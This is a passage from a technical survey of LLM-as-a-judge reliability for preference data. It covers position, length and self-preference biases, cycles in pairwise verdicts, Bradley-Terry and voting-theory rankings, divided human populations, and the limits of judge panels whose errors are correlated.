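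Changing the judge had little effect on the ranking in one multilingual test. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that mixed English, Spanish and Chinese. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers to two of the three types of task had the right meaning, and GPT-4.1 then judged the same 32,400 answers. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.981, and no model moved by more than two places. The judges still disagreed on many answers. GPT-4.1 accepted 2,175 that Claude had rejected and rejected only 218 that Claude had accepted. Because GPT-4.1 was more lenient towards almost every model, scores rose but the order of the models changed little.

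Several features of this test favoured a stable ranking. The judge compared each answer with a reference or a narrow rule and gave it a 1 or a 0. Fixed rules checked whether the answer used the right language and format, so those results were the same under both judges. The models' scores also ranged widely, from 54% to 84% on the full benchmark.

Pairwise judging can be just as stable when questions have a correct answer. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt used five judges and a Bradley-Terry fit to rank models on five benchmarks with known answers. Kendall's tau between these rankings and rankings by accuracy was above 0.79. Correcting for style and self-preference hardly changed the judges' rankings. These studies suggest that changing the judge matters least when the models are far apart and the task has a correct answer. The candidates for a training pair often meet neither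 condition, because one model writes all of them and many prompts are open-ended.

### Why agreement about models says little about pairs

Suppose two judges compare models A and B on 1,000 prompts. Each judge prefers A on 60% of the prompts, and their verdicts are independent. Both judges rank A first, but they disagree on 48% of the prompts, because they both prefer A on 36% and both prefer B on 16%. If a developer used these verdicts to label training pairs, replacing one judge with the other would reverse nearly half the labels.

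If two judges each prefer A on a share $p$ of prompts and their verdicts are independent, they disagree on $2p(1-p)$ of the prompts, which is 18% even when $p$ is 90%. Real judges read the same answers, so their verdicts are rarely independent, but the win rates don't show how closely the verdicts are related. Two judges who each prefer A on 60% of prompts could agree on every prompt or disagree on as many as 80%.

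A leaderboard averages over prompts, so judge errors that favour model A on some prompts and model B on others cancel out. A training set keeps each of those errors as a separate label. A consistent bias remains in both.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts on individual items can change while the overall winner stays the same, even when the judge doesn't change. Two judges repeated their comparisons of two models ten times, at a setting meant to remove randomness. The same model won overall in every run, but one judge changed its verdict at least once on about 21% of the items, and the other on about 7.5%.

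In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The judges ranked the four models similarly but often disagreed on individual comparisons. Cohen's kappa for any two judges was between 0.29 and 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were two possible verdicts and each judge gave them equally often, those values would mean that two judges agreed on about 65 to 76% of pairs.

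Remeli and Hardt's work suggests that disagreements concentrate in pairs where both answers are correct or both are wrong. These made up 60% of their pairs, and the judges relied on superficial cues to choose between the answers. A ranking of the models based only on these pairs still had a tau of 0.68 with the ranking by accuracy, probably because a more accurate model also tends to write in ways that judges like. This correlation is little help when the pairs are used for training, because one of two equally correct answers is labeled as better.

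### What makes judges differ

Researchers have measured five main causes of differences between judges' rankings: the order in which the outputs are shown, their length and style, a judge's bias toward its own outputs, the wording of the judge's prompt, and the judge's weak ability at the task. Developers often try to correct for these by showing each pair in both orders, hiding the names of the models that wrote the outputs, or controlling for length. Each method addresses only part of the problem.

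| Cause | Swapping the order | Hiding names | Controlling length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Removes it, but leaves some pairs undecided | No effect | No effect |
| Length | No effect | No effect | Removes most of it |
| Other features of style | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Self-preference | No effect | Removes only the part caused by labels | No effect |
| Prompt wording | Removes only its effect on position bias | No effect | No effect |
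| Weak ability | Exposes some unreliable verdicts | No effect | No effect |

### Position

When Zarei and colleagues required judges to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. If a developer showed DeepSeek each pair once in random order, the order would decide about half the labels.

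The direction of the position bias depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after them, it chose whichever came first on 7% and whichever came second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

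Position bias also varies widely between judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far each judge's share of wins for one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias but also the most repeatable verdicts, so repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't expose the bias.

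A test on one task doesn't show how a judge will behave on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. But on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second in both orders for 68 pairs and the first in both orders for 38.

Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent winners removes the bias from the labels, but it doesn't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, that rule would keep between 47% and 76% of the pairs of summaries. When judges could also declare a tie, they became less consistent between the two orders in six of eight settings, often because they named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other.

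The judges were most consistent when they could declare a tie and first had to analyse each summary on criteria such as coherence and informativeness. This cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65% compared with judging by the same criteria without the tie option or the analysis. But the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29% of these comparisons, and declared a tie both times in more than half. A developer would get cleaner preference pairs but would need several times as many candidates to get the same number.

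### Length and style

In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article. The average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

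Judges differ in how much they favour length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from useful detail by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Three judges favoured the padded versions, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's measure of length preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions at −0.12. Replacing Claude with one of the first three could therefore reverse the label on a pair that includes a padded answer. But every judge usually chose a complete answer over one that had been cut short.

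Padding may bias larger and newer judges less. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues measured a padding bias of 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between length difference and verdict never exceeded 0.011. But even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if fuller answers are often better, so the low correlation may reflect the measure more than the judges. Norman and colleagues also warn against assuming their result holds for other prompts and tasks.

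A developer can control length by rewriting the outputs, as Zarei and colleagues did, or by dropping pairs with very different lengths, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. Neither approach affects other features of style. Remeli and Hardt found that an answer's chance of winning fell from 81% to 29% when it contained repetitive text. The effect disappeared when only one of the two answers was correct. Style seems to decide a comparison mainly when the judge finds no difference in correctness.

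### Self-preference

A judge may favour its own outputs because it recognises its style, or because it can't answer the question. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also prefer its own wrong answer when it acts as the judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for this by comparing such verdicts with a baseline in which the judge could not be favouring itself. Only 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant. The remaining examples accounted for about 90% of the total self-preference measured, so the correction mostly removed weak cases.

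A judge may also favour related models. In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played a human user in conversations, and four judges decided whether GPT-4o or the real person sounded more human. GPT-4o and GPT-5 tended to choose GPT-4o, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear preference or chose the real person. This looks like a preference for their own model family, but the OpenAI judges may also apply similar criteria for how people write. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons of this kind can confuse bias with real differences in quality.

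Other tests found no such pattern. In the study of summaries, GPT-OSS-120b didn't favour its own summaries more than the other judges did overall. When Zhan and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-4.1, the GPT models gained less than the other models, although they also had less room to improve on one task.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the judge or another model as the author can bias verdicts in both directions. Hiding these labels helps only if the judge would otherwise see them, and most of the pipelines described earlier have no reason to show them. The remaining bias comes from the text itself. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, regardless of who is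 named as the author. Using a judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of this problem, but that judge may have preferences of its own.

### Prompt wording

Changing the judge's instructions can affect the ranking as much as changing the judge. In the study of marketing briefs, GPT-4o's ranking of models on one kind of brief had a correlation of 0.17 with the human ranking when it was given a prompt to judge as a creative strategist, and 0.52 with a prompt that balanced originality and craft. For Claude 4 Sonnet, on another kind of brief, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.24. No single prompt was best for every judge.

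These prompts described different standards, so some change in order is reasonable. Wording can also matter when the standard stays the same. Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt for the Mistral version that gave nearly every proposal the same score, and the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The paraphrase made no difference to the previous version, so testing the prompt on that version would not have revealed the problem.

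Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes similar tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Across eight models, judges chose the option labelled "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the labels or phrasing changed this rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. With one set of labels, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. In another test, changing only the comparison prompt considerably reordered an Elo ranking of haiku.

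Swapping the order of the two responses can cancel the part of this effect that comes from their position. The rest requires testing, for example by judging a sample of pairs under several paraphrases of the prompt and counting how many labels change.

### Weak ability at the task

A judge that can't tell which answer is correct has to decide on some other basis. Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better. The judges scored similarly on MT-Bench, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose it for its agreement with people would have had one of the worst judges for mathematics and code.

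Position bias often increases when the questions get harder. Swapping the answers changed 8% of Llama's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 13% and 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest judges on JudgeBench, changed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench. Among the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested on LLMBar, accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts had a correlation of −0.96. This is consistent with judges relying on position when they can't tell which answer is better, though a correlation across eight models from two families doesn't prove it.

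Swapping the order therefore catches some of a weak judge's errors, because a judge that picks at random will often give different verdicts in the two orders. It can't catch an error the judge makes in both orders. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on only 46% of the LLMBar pairs, slightly worse than chance, so the misleading answers evidently led it to some wrong verdicts. For tasks like these, a developer needs a stronger judge or a check that doesn't depend on a judge, such as the tests Cai and colleagues used to identify faulty programs.

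## When no single ranking fits the comparisons: cycles and divided groups

Ranking answers means assuming that preferences are transitive: if answer A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Preferences that break this rule are called non-transitive, and the simplest case is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no order of the three agrees with every verdict. A ranking can also fail without a cycle, when groups of people want such different things that one order suits only some of them.

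### How cycles arise

A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who analysed the problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These three 2–1 majorities form a cycle. Counting votes doesn't produce a ranking either, because every answer gets three of its six possible votes.

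One judge can produce the same cycle if it weighs several criteria. For example, accuracy, clarity and brevity can take the place of the three people if the judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of these criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found that cycles were widespread when metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length each counted as a vote on which language model was better.

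Chance also creates cycles. In the earlier example, the first judge preferred A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 80%. These rates nearly fit a single set of scores, but if the judge compares each pair only once, its verdicts form a cycle 18% of the time. A judge that flips a coin for every pair produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely results are cycles. One cycle is therefore weak evidence that a judge's standards are inconsistent.

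### What Bradley-Terry does with a cycle

A Bradley-Terry fit gives scores even when the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose a judge compares each pair of answers ten times, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A eight times out of ten. Each answer wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so all three get the same score. The fit then predicts an even chance for every pair, even though each pair split 8–2.

If the schedule is uneven, the fit does produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on the schedule. Suppose the judge never compares A with C. The fit puts A first and C last, and estimates that A would beat C 94% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Leaving out the comparisons between A and B instead puts B first, and leaving out those between B and C puts C first. Comparing one pair more often has a milder effect. With 30 comparisons of A and B and ten of each other pair, A finishes 124 Elo points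 ahead of B, with C halfway between them, even though C beat A in eight of their ten comparisons. The result of a knockout tournament also depends on the schedule. If A and B play first and the winner meets C, C wins 68% of the time.

A cycle matters less for training pairs if it leaves out the worst candidate. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. A developer who pairs the best answer with the worst has to pick the chosen output at random from A, B and C, but D is clearly the rejected one. A developer who keeps every pair gets three that contradict one another. Each answer in the cycle is chosen once and rejected once across these three pairs, so their gradients cancel at the start of DPO.

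Developers can count cycles without searching for them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that dates back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith. If a judge compares every pair of $n$ candidates once, without ties, and candidate $i$ wins $w_i$ times, the number of three-way cycles is

$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i}\binom{w_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all the groups of three, or triples. The sum counts the consistent triples, in which one candidate beats the other two, so subtracting it leaves the number of cycles. In the example with D, the wins are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of cycles to the largest possible number of cycles. Four candidates can have at most two cycles, so the coefficient here is 0.5. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would score 1, so the coefficient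 measures consistency, not accuracy.

### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often two OpenAI models produced cycles when judging answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark. They chose four sets of three models, some close in ability and some far apart. For each instruction, the judge compared the three models' answers in pairs, in both orders, and they averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions with a cycle.

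| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when all three models were similar, which is also the usual situation when one model writes all the candidates. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was close to the 25% expected from coin flips, however much the models differed. On more than 96% of instructions, it changed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. Position bias wasn't the only cause of cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo produced some even on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its preferences.

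Judging each pair of answers in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44%. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with reasoning, although reasoning made the judge more accurate. A developer who picked the prompt with the fewest cycles could therefore end up with a less accurate judge. Pointwise scoring cannot produce cycles, because the judge gives each answer a single number.

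When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions in a round-robin of 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the cycles among three models disappeared. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley-Terry would then predict 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude, but the actual win rate was 0.72.

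Such inconsistencies are another reason why a ranking against a fixed opponent depends on the choice of opponent. The team ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. This test is strict, since a tiny difference can make two nearly equal models swap places.

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the whole round-robin brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's human votes than comparing each model with a fixed opponent did. With a correction for answer length, the Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, so 177 of the 190 pairs formed by the 20 models were in the same order as on Chatbot Arena, up from 173. Without the correction, the number rose from 155 to 160. The round-robin therefore added only four or five matching pairs, compared with the 18 that the length correction added to the fixed-opponent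 ranking.

Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM) to avoid matching each new model with all the others. It works like a binary search, using the Bradley-Terry scores from the matches so far to choose the new model's next opponent and narrow down its place in the ranking. Adding a model to a leaderboard of $M$ models takes about $\log_2 M$ matches, or five instead of 19 for a leaderboard of 20. SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round-robin's.

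SWIM is less suited to ranking the candidate answers for one prompt. Each step of the search would depend on a single verdict instead of verdicts on 805 instructions, so one error could put a good answer in the wrong half of the ranking.

### Newer judges

More recent judges still produce cycles, and the rates vary widely. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, the share of triples that formed a cycle ranged from 0.8% (Llama 3.1 70B) to 4.1% (Mistral Small 3.1). Because eight summaries form 56 triples, even these low rates left between 33 and 50% of documents with at least one cycle. When Llama judged fluency, 67% of documents had at least one. The worst document for Mistral had 17 cycles, more than the 14 expected from coin flips.

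Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. For one judge, the repaired ranking agreed with human ratings on one more pair of summarisation systems than ranking by win rate did. For another judge it agreed on one fewer, and for the other two it made no difference. The cycles were more useful as a warning that a document's summaries were hard to tell apart, because they clustered in a minority of documents where this was the case.

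Zarei and colleagues found even fewer cycles with judges that included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. At most 1.7% of triples formed a cycle in any setting, and half of the settings had no cycles. But they counted only triples in which all three comparisons had the same winner in both orders, which left between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples. This filter excludes many close calls, where cycles are most likely.

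Newer judges can be less consistent than older ones. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates leave out some triples in which two verdicts already ruled out a cycle, so they are higher than they would be over all triples.

Generating more candidates makes cycles more likely. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on ranking people who needed housing or emergency care, and the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. In their Bradley-Terry simulation, the share falls towards zero. But each item added to the simulation extends the range of quality, while the real tests used random subsets of the same cases. Random subsets of any size have the same share of cyclic triples on average, regardless of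 the judge. Candidates that one model writes for a prompt resemble random subsets, so the number of cyclic triples grows with the total number of triples. If 2% of triples are cyclic, four candidates have 0.08 cyclic triples on average, eight have 1.1 and sixteen have 11.

Noise around one order does not seem to explain all of these cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare 50 items many times in each of four sets: city populations, half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people in moral dilemmas. If noisy choices come from one order, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the wording and presentation order stayed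 the same. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several consistent orders often predicted the models' choices better than one order did. On this account, a single model resembles Condorcet's group, with a different member answering each time. The estimated number of orders varied from one for Gemma 3 12B on three of the tasks to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. The estimate for DeepSeek was also high, at about four, for half-lives, which have correct answers, so at least some of the orders probably reflect different mistakes rather than different values.

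### Groups of people with different preferences

Human judges differ in more lasting ways, so a ranking also depends on whom a developer asks. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) studied this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* using HUMAINE, a project of the recruitment platform Prolific. The project recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chatted with two anonymous language models side by side for at least three turns, then chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model that allowed for ties, which gave each of the 28 language models an overall score and an adjustment for each group.

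Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so sampling error explains some of the movement. But the groups were similar in size, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the larger shifts for age.

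The top of the ranking was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall and did better among older people. An earlier account of the project, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, concludes that the differences between groups did not fundamentally change the highest ranks.

Public leaderboards often have much younger voters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard based on votes from users of the company's chat application, reports that 58.2% of its users were aged 18 to 34, only 7.4% were 55 or over, and 88.6% had a college degree. If preferences differ by age there as they did in HUMAINE, such a leaderboard mostly reflects younger people's preferences, however many votes it collects.

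*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), unrelated to the summarisation study called *PRISM*, tested a wider population. Its participants were born in 75 countries and rated up to four models' answers to prompts they wrote. The researchers ranked 21 models from 6,669 conversations, then repeated the ranking for subsets of participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B dropped seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B gained seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 dropped four in the United States.

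The ranking also changed with the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This complicates the regional comparison, because people in different places may ask about different things. Chance complicates it too, because the top-ranked model often changed between random samples of 100 people, even when only the top ten models were compared. Still, the study found groups of people who had asked almost identical questions, such as whether God exists, but preferred different answers.

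The study also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Models chosen by 100 randomly drawn men in the United States suited the population less well than models chosen by 100 people from the representative sample. When 100 white people chose, average satisfaction rose slightly, but non-white people were worse off. No model satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four.

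### Identical comparisons, different people

Pooled comparisons can hide these divisions completely. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example with two populations and six models, labelled a to f.

| Population | Share of people | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | a b c d e f |
| First | 40% | f e d c b a |
| Second | 10% for each order | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

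For each of the 15 pairs, 60% of people in each population prefer the model with the earlier letter. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the models from a to f in both cases, and collecting more votes would not reveal the difference between the populations.

The same ranking suits the second population much better than the first. Suppose each person tries the top three models, a, b and c. Everyone in the second population finds their favourite among them, but 40% of people in the first find only the three models they like least, and their favourite, f, is ranked last.

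The difference matters even if people receive only one answer. Suppose a to f are answers to a prompt, and a developer wants to avoid giving anyone their least favourite. In the first population, f is the riskiest choice, because 60% of people like it least. In the second, f is the only safe choice, because everyone puts it fourth. The pairwise results are the same for both populations, so the developer can't tell from them which case applies.

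To distinguish the two populations, a developer needs several comparisons from the same person. In the first population, someone who prefers f to e will also prefer b to a, but this is not always true in the second. Many leaderboards collect too few votes per person for this test. About 60% of participants in SEAL Showdown made three comparisons or fewer.

### Alternatives from voting theory

Voting theorists object to Bradley-Terry even when there is no cycle. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a model can beat every other model head to head and still not rank first under Bradley-Terry. Suppose A beats both B and C 51–49, and B beats C 90–10. B's large win over C gives it 139 wins in total to A's 102, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first. Adding near-copies of C would increase B's lead. The same could happen with training data,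 since a model that writes eight answers to a prompt may write several that are nearly identical.

Khalaf and colleagues favour a maximal lottery, which gives each candidate a probability instead of a rank. It sets the probabilities so that a candidate drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If one candidate beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1, so A wins in the example above. In a three-candidate cycle with equal margins, each candidate gets one third. Adding copies of a candidate splits its probability among them and leaves the other candidates' probabilities unchanged.

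A maximal lottery can still serve some groups badly, so Khalaf and colleagues also propose a robust version that maximises the win rate in the worst-off group. They tested both on LMArena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one split the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the lowest win rate across the language groups.

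Haghtalab and colleagues keep a ranking but add a condition called local stability. For the top $k$ models, it requires that no more than $1/k$ of people prefer some excluded model to all $k$ of them. In the first population, the ranking fails because 40% of people, more than one third, prefer f to a, b and c. In the second population, nobody prefers an excluded model to all three. In tests with data derived from LMArena, Bradley-Terry rankings could violate this condition, while their method came much closer to meeting it.

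### The need for one answer

These methods are easier to apply to leaderboards than to training data. A leaderboard can list several winners for different users, but a preference pair has only one chosen output, and a person who sends a prompt usually receives one answer. A reward model is even more restrictive because it gives every answer a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that such scores can represent people's preferences only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of possible answers grows.

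This is a good argument against training on a shortlist, but a weaker one against a lottery. A language model normally samples its answers, so it can give A, B and C each some of the time. Ordinary DPO on all three pairs of an evenly balanced cycle has a similar effect, because it leaves the answers' relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. Picking one of the three as the chosen output would push the model towards that answer for no good reason. A developer who wants one pair per prompt should therefore drop any prompt whose top candidates form a cycle, or compare those candidates again.

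A maximal lottery doesn't help with the divided population, though, because a beats every other answer 60–40. The lottery always picks a, so 40% of people always get the answer they like least. The second population produces the same lottery, because the method uses only the pairwise results. To serve both groups, the model would need information about who is asking, and the training data would have to record which group each verdict came from.

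## Combining several judges

Judges often rank the same outputs differently, so a developer may combine the verdicts of several judges. How much this improves the labels depends mainly on whether the judges make mistakes on the same outputs.

### Votes, averages and medians

For pairwise comparisons, the simplest method is a majority vote. Each judge picks the better output, and the output with more votes is labeled as chosen. Every judge has the same weight. Voting improves accuracy if each judge is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated.

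For pointwise scores, the developer can average the judges' scores. This assumes that the judges use the scale the same way and that their errors cancel. Suppose two judges give answer A a 7 and answer B a 6, while a third gives A a 2 and B a 9. A wins the vote 2–1, but B has the higher average, 7 against 5.3, because the third judge's scores are further apart. In *CyclicJudge*, Qwen gave all five models nearly the same average score on MT-Bench, so it has almost no influence on how a panel's average ranks them. Rescaling the judges' scores to the same spread would give Qwen equal influence, but it would mostly magnify noise.

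A third method orders the candidates by the median of the ranks that the judges give them. An answer ranked first, second and fourth has a median rank of 2, and the median would still be 2 if the last judge had ranked it eighth. The method works as long as only a minority of judges misplace any one candidate. It ignores how far apart the scores were, and with only three judges it often produces ties.

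The strictest method keeps only the pairs on which all the judges agree. It relies on judges rarely making the same mistake, and it discards many close pairs along with the wrong labels.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges each pick the better output 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs and exactly two are right on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If all three are wrong on the same 20% of pairs, the majority is right on 80%, the same as a single judge.

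Most panels fall between these extremes. In their July 2026 audit of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, Yang and colleagues model these panels by letting a judge's chance of being right vary from pair to pair. That chance follows a beta distribution with parameters $p(1/\rho-1)$ and $(1-p)(1/\rho-1)$, where $p$ is the judge's average accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors. For three judges with 80% accuracy, the model gives these results.

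| Correlation between errors | Majority correct | Pairs with a unanimous verdict | Unanimous verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 76% | 88.4% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 86% | 84.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 98% | 80.7% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes more than four fifths of the gain from voting. Keeping only the pairs on which all judges agree still helps at that correlation, though it discards about a quarter of the data.

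The correlations in the audit were higher than 0.5. Yang and colleagues built juries by asking one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Allowing for the correlation reduced this to 0.8 and 0.4 points. The errors were clearly not independent, although the predictions fit so closely partly because the correlation was calculated from the same votes.

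The paper's example of a small gain from voting is less persuasive. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because the model is right less than half the time, voting with independent errors would have lowered its accuracy to 44.5% with three votes and 43.1% with five. The small rise is probably chance.

Using different models reduces the problem without solving it. The audit's mixed juries also did worse than independent errors would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven companies. He converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, into an effective number of independent votes:

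$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs with known answers, the average correlation was 0.44, so nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.3. The majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for independent judges.

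Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. On one of Kohli's other tasks, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, two models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

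Panels are still useful when a developer has no labelled data to identify the best judge, because voting avoids the risk of picking a poor one. On the sentence task, where the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best judge (71.8%).

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity is therefore a useful filter, but the 9% error rate is far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people also disagreed about many of the items.

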